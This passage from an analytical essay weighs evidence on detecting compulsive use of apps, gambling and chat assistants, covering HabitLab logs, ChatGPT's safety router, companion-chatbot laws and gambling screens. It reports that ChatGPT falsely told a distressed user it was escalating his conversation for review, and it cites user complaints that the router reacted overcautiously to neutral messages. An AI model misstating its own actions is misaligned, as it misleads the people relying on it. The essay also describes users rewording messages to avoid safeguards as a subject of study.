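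HabitLab is a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on websites they choose, most often Facebook and YouTube. In *Not Now, Ask Later*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) analysed logs from more than 8,000 unpaid users to trace how they drifted towards easier settings.

The extension offers interventions at three levels of difficulty. An easy one shows a timer on the page. A medium one may hide the news feed until the user asks for it, and a hard one may count down and then close the tab. To check whether harder interventions had a larger effect, the researchers compared Facebook visits to which HabitLab had randomly assigned an intervention or none. The median visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one. With 14 million visits in the data, chance can't explain these differences. The figures cover only the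 length of single visits, so they don't show whether people came back more often or went to another site.

A hard intervention thus shortened a typical visit by about a third, and users could choose one at any time. The first of the three main studies examined their choices. When they installed the extension, 8,372 users answered a question about how difficult they wanted the interventions to be. Most wanted some intervention, "easy" was the most popular answer, and "none" was the least popular. HabitLab then showed the question again when they visited their chosen sites. Among the 1,240 users who answered at least 200 times, 73 per cent chose no intervention by the 200th answer. They still had the extension installed, but it did little except record their time.

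The 73 per cent applies to an unusual group, because people who removed the extension or ignored its questions never reached 200 answers. The most annoyed users had presumably left by then, as had those whose problem was solved.

In the second study, the researchers tested whether the questions were a burden. Users took a median of 1.55 seconds to answer, and visits were no shorter or longer when the question appeared. But how often it appeared affected how long people kept HabitLab. The researchers randomly assigned 1,108 users to see the question on every visit, half of visits, a quarter of visits or none. At any given time, users who saw it on a quarter of visits were 22 per cent less likely to stop using HabitLab than those who saw it on every visit. Users who never saw it were not clearly less likely to stop than those who always did.

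The answers were also very predictable. If HabitLab asked at most once a day and otherwise reused the user's last answer, it would be right about 95 per cent of the time. Asking once a week would lower that to 93 per cent.

In the third study, 644 users chose a difficulty and then also chose whether HabitLab would ask again on the next visit, in an hour, in a day or in a week. The chosen difficulty applied until then. The most common combination was no intervention now and another question on the next visit. 44 per cent of users chose the next visit more often than any other interval, and this preference did not fade among people who answered many times.

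Kovacs and colleagues point out that this is a strange way to use the tool. Users who had lost interest in cutting down should have chosen to be left alone for a week. If their wishes really changed from visit to visit, they should often have switched back to a harder intervention, but few did. The researchers suggest that users wanted to enjoy the site now without admitting that they had given up, and that asking for another chance next time let them keep believing they were about to cut down.

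This fits Ainslie's account of excuses closely, since a request to be asked again next time helps a person believe that this time is an exception. The logs don't show what users believed, though. Some may have liked the question as a reminder, even though it didn't shorten their visits. Others may have installed HabitLab to meet a deadline and lost interest afterward.

### Choosing a limit the day before

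People sometimes keep limits that they can lift. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Some received a phone app that let them set daily time limits for their other apps. A new or looser limit took effect only the next day. Most users who reached a limit could postpone it after a delay, which the researchers varied between groups. Participants received no payment for using the limits, but access to them reduced time on social media and similar apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks.

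Timing may partly explain the contrast with HabitLab, which asked people to choose just as they opened the site they wanted to see. In Thaler and Shefrin's model, the doer answered HabitLab's question, while it is mostly the planner who sets a limit that starts tomorrow. Ainslie's formula also predicts that the man with the assistant will set a strict limit if asked at noon and no limit if asked at midnight.

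HabitLab's logs show which setting people chose, while the economists measured how much people used their phones. People may often postpone a limit and still use their phones less than they would without one, because on some evenings they stop when they reach it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated from their model that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. If that is roughly right, people would endorse most of their use, and many of the limits they postpone may be ones they set too low.

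Parental controls differ from self-imposed limits because someone else sets them. A child who asks for another half an hour has not broken a promise to herself, so the request is poor evidence of compulsion, however often she makes it. In a 2024 review of research on parental control tools, Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone found that some studies reported benefits, others found little or no effect, and others found harm, such as conflict between parents and children.

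A child who reaches a screen-time limit can usually either ask for more time or move to another device or a friend's phone. Her parents can see a request and talk to her about it, but if she moves to another device, their weekly report shows a fall in screen time. Parents who refuse every request may therefore see less screen time reported than parents who sometimes agree, even if their children spend just as long online.

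### What the log shows after each

If the assistant in the earlier example locked the man's account at midnight and he moved to a different assistant, a company that judged the lock by activity on the account would count it as a complete success. Likewise, a gambling operator whose customer joins a national register may see one or two refused log-ins in the first week and no activity after that, even if the customer is gambling elsewhere.

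When the ban ends, the gap in a customer's record can mislead the company again. A customer who spent the year gambling on illegal sites returns with the same twelve-month gap as one who didn't gamble at all. British guidance partly allows for this by listing earlier self-exclusion as a marker of harm, but that marker applies equally to both customers. Their banks might be able to tell them apart, since payments to illegal operators can appear in bank statements, as the Commission's study of bank records showed. Schemes such as GamProtect can't, because they connect only licensed companies.

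Now suppose the man can postpone the midnight lock by fifteen minutes as often as he likes. On a typical night he postpones it eight times and stops at 2 a.m. The company can see when he set the limit, how often he postponed it and whether he ever loosened it permanently. This gives it a single record of what he intended and what he did, which it would lose if he moved to another service.

That record still needs interpretation, because a person who postpones a limit every night may have set it badly. HabitLab's two questions help because the answers are more informative together. Someone who is content with his use might choose "no intervention", and someone who likes to keep his options open might choose "ask me next time". It is harder to call someone content if he gives both answers two hundred times in a row, though how far that pattern is evidence of compulsion is a separate question.

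The pattern was informative partly because HabitLab did not act on it. If HabitLab had imposed a hard intervention on anyone who gave that pair of answers ten times, users could have avoided it by asking to be left alone for a week or by removing the extension. A company that acts on overrides therefore risks turning them into displacement. The second HabitLab study suggests that even mild friction carries this risk, since people left HabitLab sooner when it asked them a two-second question on every visit than when it asked on a quarter of visits.

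## Chat assistants that act on signs of distress or reliance

Since September 2025, ChatGPT has passed some messages to a more cautious model based on what users write, whereas gambling limits and screen-time tools mostly respond to how much people gamble or use their devices. This is the best-documented case of friction in a chat assistant, although much of the documentation comes from annoyed users.

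### How the routing works

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI said that in its tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

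Users noticed on 27 September that ChatGPT was switching models, before OpenAI had told them the switching had begun. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system may switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such contexts. The router works message by message, and the switch is temporary.

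Suppose the man who talks to an assistant until three in the morning tells it that nobody else understands him. The router may pass that message to the cautious model, which answers in a different tone. If he then asks for a pancake recipe, his usual model replies.

OpenAI soon changed which model answered the messages. According to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), people who had selected a non-reasoning model, or had let ChatGPT choose, would now get GPT-5 Instant for sensitive parts of a conversation, because it answers faster.

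Despite this friction, the user gets an answer, but it comes from a model he didn't choose and may find cold. If he came for warmth, he loses part of what he wanted.

### What OpenAI counts as emotional reliance

OpenAI described its approach to reliance in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

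This definition is close to compulsive use but not the same, because a person can put an assistant ahead of his friends and approve of doing so. The company also can't see his friendships or obligations unless he mentions them.

OpenAI handles reliance mainly through training. An update on 3 October trained the default model to encourage contact with other people when, for example, a user says he prefers talking to AI. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, OpenAI's automated grader scored the updated model as behaving as the company wanted 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians found 42 per cent fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

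These figures describe the model's replies, so they don't show whether anyone became less reliant. A score of 97 per cent means that the model follows OpenAI's rules closely. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so some experts would dispute how those rules apply.

OpenAI says it has to tolerate false alarms to find a useful share of the conversations that concern it. When a condition is this rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of users with signs of reliance and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Its likelihood ratio is 80, ten times that of the sign in the earlier example of 1,000 users. Among 100,000 users, 150 show signs of reliance. The detector flags 120 of them along with about 1,000 other people, so about 11 per cent of its flags are correct.

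### One user's test of the trigger

In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) argued that the router reacts to far more than distress. Lex, an independent user, examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT in which the assistant had a name and a personality. Technical data attached to the replies showed which model wrote each one.

A friendly remark and a question about the assistant's personality both went to a model labeled as a safety version. In one pair of messages, the chosen model handled a plain request to shorten a reply, but not the same request with praise and the assistant's name added. Lex concluded that any emotional or personal language could trigger a switch of models.

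The labels are good evidence that ChatGPT switched models, which Turley confirmed, but much weaker evidence of why it switched. Lex looked for what the messages that the router had switched had in common, which can't show how many similar messages stayed with the chosen model. The two messages in the matched pair differed in two ways, and the surrounding conversation may have differed too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that other users had found similar results, but people looking for switches tend to report the ones they find.

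OpenAI's statements are better evidence than the test that the router has a wide trigger. The September announcement gave acute distress as an example of a sensitive conversation and did not say that the router would ignore everything milder. It therefore did not make the promise that Lex accused the company of contradicting, which was to act only on acute distress. Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" could cover much of what people tell a close friend.

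### What users objected to

Many complaints were about control. Paying subscribers who chose one model sometimes got another, and they could not turn the routing off or clearly tell when it happened. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, compared this to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one subscriber reported that after a switch the conversation stayed with the restricted model whatever he typed. Support staff told him this was part of a routing test, but he suspected a bug. A bug would fit Turley's statement that switches are temporary.

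Other users objected to what the switch implied about them. When OpenAI took questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, it received more than 1,200 comments, most of them critical. The Decoder reports that people said they had set off the router by venting about work, using romantic language or describing violence in a fantasy game. Some neurodivergent users said they relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and that it now reacted overcautiously to neutral statements. The Decoder also notes that the forum attracts unusually engaged users and that most people never change the model settings.

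For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025. One had filed a disability-rights complaint against OpenAI after ChatGPT moved a conversation into what the participant called the safety system. The change of tone and a badge under the reply felt like a punishment to the participant, who said, "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling." Another participant preferred a rival assistant's fixed notices, which gave legal and medical warnings without changing the conversation.

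This seems to be a serious harm, and it differs from the annoyance of an unnecessary break reminder, which only shows a person that he has been online for a long time. When a detector wrongly flags someone who mentions being sad, the assistant's sudden change of tone can suggest to him that his sadness is dangerous.

But a person who sets off a false alarm may still be dependent. Eom and colleagues interviewed one participant who described filters that reacted to harmless talk about female sexual health. The same participant described being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and said, "I am not blind. I see that I am." A company that heard only one of those statements could easily misjudge this person.

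Some users liked the newer models. One respondent to the survey in *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) welcomed a companion that had stopped flattering mindlessly after the move to GPT-5.

### Why words are easier to change than bets

A person can often get the same comfort from a chat assistant whether or not he says he is lonely. If he learns that mentioning certain feelings switches him to the cautious model, he can leave them out and carry on with much the same conversation. A gambler can't hide loss-chasing from the operator this way, because it requires placing another bet, which the operator records.

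He also gets feedback quickly. Suppose he has eight guesses about what caused a switch, and each new message lets him rule out half of those that remain. He needs three messages, which might take him five minutes. A gambler whose operator reviewed his account once a month would need three months. A real router is harder to figure out, because its choice may depend on earlier messages and the company can change it overnight, but he would still learn much faster than the gambler.

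The user can also ask the assistant what happened. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. But its explanations of other parts of the system can be wrong. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and added that his expressions of distress automatically set off a critical moderation flag.

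A user who believed such an answer might start avoiding words that had never triggered anything. Lv and colleagues' model of secret rules predicts this kind of wasted effort. The company would then know less about how he feels.

People also learn from each other, so one person's discovery can save thousands of others from having to experiment. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found users of companion apps discussing whether a filter had become stricter that month.

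Rewording a message takes about as little effort as giving a reassuring answer, but a man who wants to tell someone he is lonely loses the chance if he has to leave that out. He can open another assistant in a few seconds and say it there, and the first company will have no record of it.

The worst result would be that people in real danger also learn to hide their distress. A user who has found that expressing strong feelings brings a colder reply may say less when he has suicidal thoughts, which is when a cautious model and a helpline number could matter most. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. The risk is a stronger reason to worry about false alarms than the irritation they cause, because each one gives a user practice in hiding distress.

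### What researchers have found about rewording and leaving

The study by Lee and colleagues comes closest to measuring these reactions. Between October and December 2025 they collected 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13.

Many of the people Lee and colleagues studied changed how they spoke to avoid refusals or safety responses. Some replaced words they thought would set off a safeguard, and some added statements about how they understood their relationship with the companion. At least six of the 13 interviewees had moved a companion to another assistant or to a model running on their own computer, usually by copying over saved memories and instructions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the disruptions rarely ended a relationship.

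The added statements, such as an assurance that the user knows the relationship is a simulation, are a clear case of performed endorsement.

People differed on which workarounds they considered acceptable. One interviewee would not try to break the safeguards, because that seemed like hacking, but did use instructions meant to keep them from triggering. Asking the companion to behave in a certain way apparently felt to this person like part of the relationship. A company looking at the log might count both tactics as evasion.

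The study can't show how common this is. Its participants came from communities where people exchange such advice, and all the survey respondents had been in a close relationship with a chatbot for at least two months. The researchers kept only 43 of 502 survey responses after removing spam and poor answers. In the Reddit data, 33.4 per cent of the discussion concerned reactions to model changes or ways of coping with them, but that figure doesn't measure how many users evaded anything.

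These people were also reacting to more than routing. In August 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on short notice, and many users were trying to recover a familiar personality. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o, found that users complained about losing choice and control, and about disruption to their work. Someone who moved to another assistant after that may have wanted a better writing partner.

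No published study appears to give the share of ChatGPT users who reword their messages, hide their feelings or leave because of the routing. The evidence consists of forum posts and small samples of volunteers. OpenAI could estimate part of the answer by checking whether users write less emotionally in the week after being routed once than similar users who were not routed, but it could not see what they wrote to a competitor's chatbot.

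### What rewording leaves visible

A user can change what he writes about without changing when or for how long he uses the assistant. If he talks about football instead of loneliness, the log still shows that he was active until three in the morning. Hiding the hours is harder than changing the wording, because he has to spend some of them elsewhere or go to bed earlier.

He also can't easily hide that he came back after saying he would stop. If he writes at 11:50 p.m. that he is going to bed at midnight, then sends another message at 12:20 a.m., the company has a record of both what he intended and his failure to do it. One return means little, since he may have come back only to check a train time, but ten in a month would be much better evidence.

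Users' resolutions to cut back also become a weaker signal if the company openly acts on them, because users can stop announcing new ones, though they can't withdraw those they have already written down.

To use the signal, the company has to connect conversations that may be days apart. OpenAI already does something similar for more serious dangers. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reports that on difficult test cases spread over several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others.

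OpenAI uses the summaries only for those dangers, not for reliance. Extending them to reliance would let ChatGPT detect when someone breaks a resolution, but it would also mean keeping notes on the private habits of people who are in no danger. The summaries can also be wrong, and in OpenAI's tests they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factuality. If ChatGPT wrongly recorded that a user wanted to quit, he could get unwanted reminders and might have trouble finding out why.

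### ChatGPT and its competitors in 2026

Part of the original dispute lapsed when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1 per cent of users still picked it on any given day. That figure covers only people still using ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how many of GPT-4o's admirers had already left.

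Users can no longer choose the model that many of them most resented the router switching them away from. OpenAI's May update also relies on training and background notes rather than on a visible change of model. It is unclear how often ChatGPT still switches models for a sensitive message. If the caution is built into the model that everyone uses, users will find it harder to tell when they have triggered it. That will make it harder for them to learn what triggers it and to object to being treated differently.

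Break reminders have attracted much less anger. By September 2025, OpenAI had introduced them for all users as prompts that appear during long sessions. Session length triggers them, so rewording messages doesn't prevent them, and users can dismiss them.

OpenAI also tries to work out which users are under 18. When it introduced age prediction in January 2026, it said the system considers how old an account is, the hours its owner is usually active, patterns of use, and the age the person gives. An adult mistaken for a teenager can verify their age, but that means giving up some privacy. One participant in the study by Eom and colleagues supported age limits but objected to OpenAI's planned use of an outside verification company.

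In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, notes that this version deals with overuse mainly through tools such as Quiet Hours, which lets parents block access at set times. In *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute reports that no alert reached the parents when its testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's. The warning signs were visible, as they were in the Betfred case.

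*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that Character.AI, a companion service, banned users under 18 in October 2025 after lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on it. This is almost the same as the distinction between compelled and wholehearted users, but Claude has to judge it mostly from what the person chooses to write.

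### Laws on companion chatbots

California, New York and China now regulate companion chatbots. *CA SB243* and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* and *Section 1702* (2025) require operators to give timed notices and to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services* (2026) took effect on 15 July 2026 and, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026), require providers to detect emotional distress and limit excessive use.

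| Place | Rule about time | Signs the operator must act on |
|---|---|---|
| California | For users known to be minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| New York | For all users, a notice at the start (at most once a day) and at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
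| China | Limits on excessive use | Emotional distress and crises |

The two American laws don't require companies to detect reliance, and users can't avoid the timed notices by sounding less attached. But each company tracks time separately, so people who switch between assistants may never see a reminder. In California, a minor can also avoid the break reminder if the company doesn't know their age.

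China's rules go further by having providers judge users' emotional state and restrict their use, which gives users a reason to hide how they feel and how much they use the service. The final text covers services that offer continuous emotional interaction, whereas the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft (2025) covered emotional interaction in general. The draft also included an alert after two hours of uninterrupted use, according to *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. China's limits on gaming suggest that enforcement will depend heavily on whether providers can tell who is using an account.

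American legislators have continued to focus on children. In September 2026, *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026), from the California Courts Newsroom, reported that more bills had reached the governor. New York State Senate bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) would bar companies from offering companion-like features to anyone they have not established is an adult, starting in January 2027.

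Under the New York bill, until the state issues its own rules on checking age, a company could take a user's word about their age only if the user says they are a minor. This avoids the main weakness of unverified statements, which is that people can say whatever gets them what they want. Few adults would claim to be 16 to get a more restricted assistant.

Another clause would make compulsive use harder to recognise. It treats a feature as unsafe if it uses personal matters that a user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The clause is presumably meant to stop an assistant from building intimacy with a child, but read literally, it would also stop the assistant from reminding a girl that she said the night before that she wanted to talk to it less.

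## Whether evasion is itself a sign of compulsion

When users split up their hours or reword their messages to avoid detection, a service could treat the hiding itself as a sign of compulsion. On this view, people who are content with a habit have no reason to open a second account to keep it going. The idea has some clinical support, because psychiatrists count lying about gambling as a symptom of gambling disorder.

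### Lying as a symptom

The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists nine criteria for gambling disorder, and a diagnosis requires at least four. One is that the person "lies to conceal the extent of involvement with gambling". The previous edition, the DSM-IV, specifically mentioned lies to family members and therapists.

Such lies are plausible evidence of compulsion because they are risky. A man who hides gambling losses from his wife could damage his marriage if she finds out, and most people wouldn't take that risk for a pastime they could easily give up. But a contented gambler may also lie to a wife who disapproves of all betting, which is one reason to require other criteria as well.

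*The Lie Bet Questionnaire for Screening Pathological Gamblers* (Johnson et al., 1997) reduced the DSM-IV criteria to two questions. One asks whether a person has ever felt the need to bet more and more money, and the other whether they have ever had to lie to people important to them about how much they gambled. A yes to either counts as a positive result.

*Developing a Brief Problem Gambling Screen Using Clinically Validated Samples* (Volberg and Williams, 2011) reports that the first test of this Lie/Bet screen compared 191 men in Gamblers Anonymous, a self-help group, with 171 male employees of a veterans' hospital. The screen caught 99 per cent of the gamblers and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the employees, a likelihood ratio of 11. *The Lie/Bet Questionnaire for Screening Pathological Gamblers: A Follow-up Study* (Johnson, Hamer and Nora, 1998) describes a later test on 146 pathological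 gamblers and 277 other people, this time including women. The screen caught all the gamblers but wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the others, which lowered the likelihood ratio to about 7.

The first study was an easy test because its subjects were members of Gamblers Anonymous. They have usually talked about their gambling in front of a group, so they have little reason to deny on a questionnaire that they lied about it. A gambler who is still lying to his wife may well lie to the researcher too.

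Götestam, Johansson and colleagues (2004), in *Validation of the Lie/Bet Screen for Pathological Gambling*, tested the screen's two questions on 2,014 adults and 3,237 adolescents from the general population in Norway. According to Volberg and Williams, the screen identified 191 of the 206 people who met at least three DSM-IV criteria and wrongly flagged 146 others, so about 57 per cent of its positive results were correct. Volberg and Williams also say that only 196 people would have needed a full assessment, which doesn't fit these counts. Some agreement between the screen and the DSM-IV criteria was guaranteed, because the two questions cover two of those criteria.

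Volberg and Williams compared several screens with the judgement of two clinicians, who read detailed profiles of survey respondents. The closest equivalent to Lie/Bet in their data identified 88 per cent of pathological gamblers in an online survey and 78 per cent in a Canadian survey, which included only 18 of them. It identified about half of the gamblers with less severe problems.

Their online survey also shows how well the question about lying worked by itself. Fifty-nine per cent of pathological gamblers admitted lying in the past year, compared with 28.5 per cent of problem gamblers, 9 per cent of at-risk gamblers and 1 per cent of recreational ones. Counting the first two groups as having a problem and the other two as not gives a likelihood ratio of about 9, which is probably too high because the clinicians saw the answers about lying before they classified anyone. About four in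 ten pathological gamblers did not admit lying, and the survey can't show how many of them were honest with their families and how many were still hiding their gambling.

Later reviewers were cautious about the screen. Dowling, Merkouris and colleagues (2019), in *The diagnostic accuracy of brief screening instruments for problem gambling*, found that five of 20 short instruments were accurate enough to detect both problem and at-risk gambling. Lie/Bet was not one of them, though the reviewers called it promising. For *Harmful gambling* (2023), a draft evidence review, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for health services in England, looked for studies of short screens in general settings such as family doctors' surgeries. It found none that met its criteria, so it recommended no particular screen. The final guideline, *Gambling-related harms*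 (2025), suggests direct questions such as "Do you gamble?"

### Looking for lies in account data

Lying to conceal gambling is one of the nine DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder, but an operator can't ask a customer's family about it. In *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling Account-Based Tracking*, Catania and Griffiths (2021) tried to find a substitute for each criterion in the operator's own records. Maris Catania worked for Kindred Group, which supplied data on 982 British customers of its Unibet site. The data covered each customer's first three months, and the study included only people who had played for at least three weeks.

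| Criterion | Substitute in the account data | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Hours, active days, deposits, contact with staff | 126 hours per customer on average |
| Tolerance | Rising number of active days and deposits | Fourfold rise in weekly deposits on average |
| Irritability when cutting down | Abusive messages to staff | 11 customers |
| Failed attempts to stop | Removing a limit or other tool, cancelling a withdrawal of winnings | 9 customers removed a tool at least twice; 39 cancelled withdrawals |
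| Gambling when distressed | Mentioning this to staff | No cases |
| Chasing losses | Largest deposit compared with the first | Three times as large on average |
| Lying | Statements to staff that the account contradicts | No cases |
| Harm to relationships or work | Someone else asking staff to close the account | A handful of cases |
| Relying on others for money | Several credit cards, repeated requests for bonuses | 12 customers asked for a bonus more than ten times |

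To check for lying, the researchers looked for customers who, for example, denied making a deposit that appeared in the records or falsely claimed that someone had hacked their account. They found none. However, they analysed only live chats, and 67 per cent of customers never started one. A gambler also has little reason to lie about his deposits to the company that received them.

The study can't show whether the other substitutes work, because nobody assessed the customers clinically. Some are very loose. For example, a customer who tries the site with £5 and later deposits £15 has tripled his deposit, but he may not be chasing losses. Removing a limit is the substitute closest to evasion, but the researchers treated it as possible loss of control, not as lying.

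### What breaking a ban adds

The Swedish survey of 2022 allows a more direct test, because it asked self-excluders both whether they had gambled during their ban and whether they had gambling problems. Håkansson and Komzia report that 89 per cent of those who breached their ban scored as moderate-risk or problem gamblers on a standard questionnaire, compared with 69 per cent of those who kept to it. For the 65 people who breached and the 68 who did not, these percentages imply roughly the following counts:

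| Questionnaire result | Breached | Did not breach | Share who breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk or problem gambling | 58 | 47 | 55% |
| Lower score | 7 | 21 | 25% |

The likelihood ratio is 55 divided by 25, or about 2.2. Before anyone knows whether a self-excluder has breached the ban, the chance that he has a gambling problem is 105 out of 133, or 79 per cent. A breach raises it to 89 per cent, and keeping to the ban lowers it to 69 per cent. Learning of a breach would therefore give a clinician only slightly more reason to suspect a problem.

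Even this modest ratio is uncertain, because only seven people with lower scores had breached. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.3, and at 1.1 a breach would be almost useless as evidence.

Gambling during the ban may also have raised the scores. The questionnaire asks about betting larger amounts, borrowing money to gamble and criticism from other people, among other things. If someone stayed away for six months of the past year, there was less time for these things to happen than if they had gambled throughout. The breach could therefore have contributed to the high score, and the ratio would then overstate how well a breach indicates a problem that already existed. But some breaches were purchases of lottery tickets that the ban didn't cover, so the ratio could be higher for breaches that took real effort.

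In this survey, choosing to self-exclude was much better evidence of problem gambling than breaching the exclusion. Eighty per cent of gamblers who had self-excluded had moderate-risk or problem scores, compared with 21 per cent of those who had never done so. The likelihood ratio for self-exclusion was about 11.

All these figures concern gambling problems, which differ from compulsion in Frankfurt's sense. A breach may be better evidence of compulsion than of financial or social harm, since the person has broken a rule he set for himself. But that depends on why he set it. Catania's doctoral thesis, *An Empirical Investigation of Responsible Gambling Tool Use* (2022), examined 7,732 customers who had excluded themselves from one operator. Of those who chose six months, about 19 per cent had less than one day of account activity beforehand, and half had less than a week. Some were probably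 annoyed with the company and wanted to leave. If such a customer opens an account elsewhere the next day, he hasn't broken any resolution to stop gambling.

### Hiding from a company and lying to a wife

The clinical criterion gives little support to a detector that looks for second accounts or reworded messages. Mild annoyance would rarely explain why a man lies for years to his wife, whom he presumably cares about and who might help him if she knew. But it is enough to explain why someone dodges a break reminder, since doing so may deceive nobody and carries almost no risk.

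The DSM-5 wording doesn't specify whom the person must deceive, so a false statement to an operator could count, but only if it is a lie told to conceal how much the person gambles. Using a second phone to escape a nightly reminder is not a lie, and neither is leaving the word "lonely" out of a message.

Wholehearted users evade too, because false alarms annoy them or they want privacy, so whether evasion suggests compulsion depends on how often each group does it. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the service had flagged 80 compelled and 90 wholehearted users before anyone reacted. If 60 per cent of those compelled users and 20 per cent of those wholehearted users then evade, the evaders are 48 compelled and 18 wholehearted people, so 73 per cent of them are compelled. If the rates are reversed, the evaders are 16 compelled and 54 wholehearted people, and only 23 per cent are compelled.

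Evasion is a sign of compulsion only if compelled users evade more often than wholehearted ones, which is also the only case in which evasion weakens the original flag. A company that doesn't know which group evades more can't tell whether evasion is evidence for or against compulsion.

Who set the limit can help indicate whether evasion is a sign of compulsion. If a user asks an assistant at noon to lock him out at midnight, then gets around the lock at one in the morning, his request is evidence that he is in conflict with himself. If the company imposed the lock without asking him, his evasion may show only that he disagrees with the company.

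### The same ratio in a general population

Most self-excluders in the Swedish survey had a gambling problem, whether or not they breached their exclusion. Chat assistants and phones have a much wider range of users, and probably a far smaller share of them use these products compulsively.

Suppose 5 per cent of a service's users are compelled and that people evade its friction at the Swedish rates. Out of 1,000 users, 50 are compelled, and about 28 of them evade. Of the 950 wholehearted users, about 238 evade. Evasion is as strong a sign of compulsion here as it was among self-excluders, but if the service restricted all 266 evaders, about nine in ten of them would be wholehearted.

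Evasion can still add to other evidence. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 8, like the one in the earlier example, raises the probability of compulsion from 5 to 30 per cent. If the person also evades, and the two signs are independent, the probability rises to 48 per cent.

Long hours and evasion probably aren't independent signs, though, because heavy users run into friction more often and so have more occasions to get round it. The Swedish gamblers who breached their self-exclusion also seem to have been more involved in gambling generally. Håkansson and Komzia found that 47 per cent of them had played online poker in the past year, compared with 19 per cent of the other self-excluders. For online bingo, the figures were 55 and 34 per cent. A company that counted long hours and evasion as two separate signs could therefore be counting heavy use twice.

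### When evasion also triggers friction

The Swedes reported their breaches in an anonymous survey, where admitting one had no consequences. A company that restricts people for evading gives them a reason to hide the evasion too. If it links second accounts through payment cards and locks the owners out, some people will pay another way or move to a different service.

The people the company still catches may be mostly those who never thought they had anything to hide, such as a woman who keeps separate accounts for work and home. Suppose that 20 of the 28 compelled evaders learn to conceal their second accounts, but only 60 of the 238 wholehearted ones do. The company would then catch 8 compelled and 178 wholehearted users. About 4 per cent of those it catches would be compelled, slightly less than the 5 per cent it would find by picking users at random.

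## Designs that hold up better and what they cost

A company can allow for hidden use by lowering the threshold at which its system acts, but then people whose use was never compulsive have to hide some of it or put up with the friction.

### What a stricter rule asks of wholehearted users

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for a broad class of cases. In their model, applied here, each user's features imply some likelihood that the user is wholehearted and so deserves to be left alone. The company leaves alone everyone whose likelihood reaches a threshold. If nobody gamed the rule, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5, where a user is as likely to be wholehearted as not. Once people game it, the most accurate threshold is at least 0.5 and usually higher. But the social burden never falls as the threshold rises, and any rule more accurate than the 0.5 rule imposes a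 larger burden, because wholehearted users must do more to prove that they mean it.

Suppose that everyone who uses a service for less than three hours a night is wholehearted, that these users are spread evenly between zero and three hours, and that everyone above three hours is compelled. Hiding an hour of use takes 0.5 units of effort, and avoiding friction is worth 1 unit.

| Trigger | Compelled users who escape | Average burden on wholehearted users |
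|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Those between 3 and 5 hours | 0 |
| 2 hours | Those between 3 and 4 hours | 0.08 |
| 1 hour | None | 0.33 |

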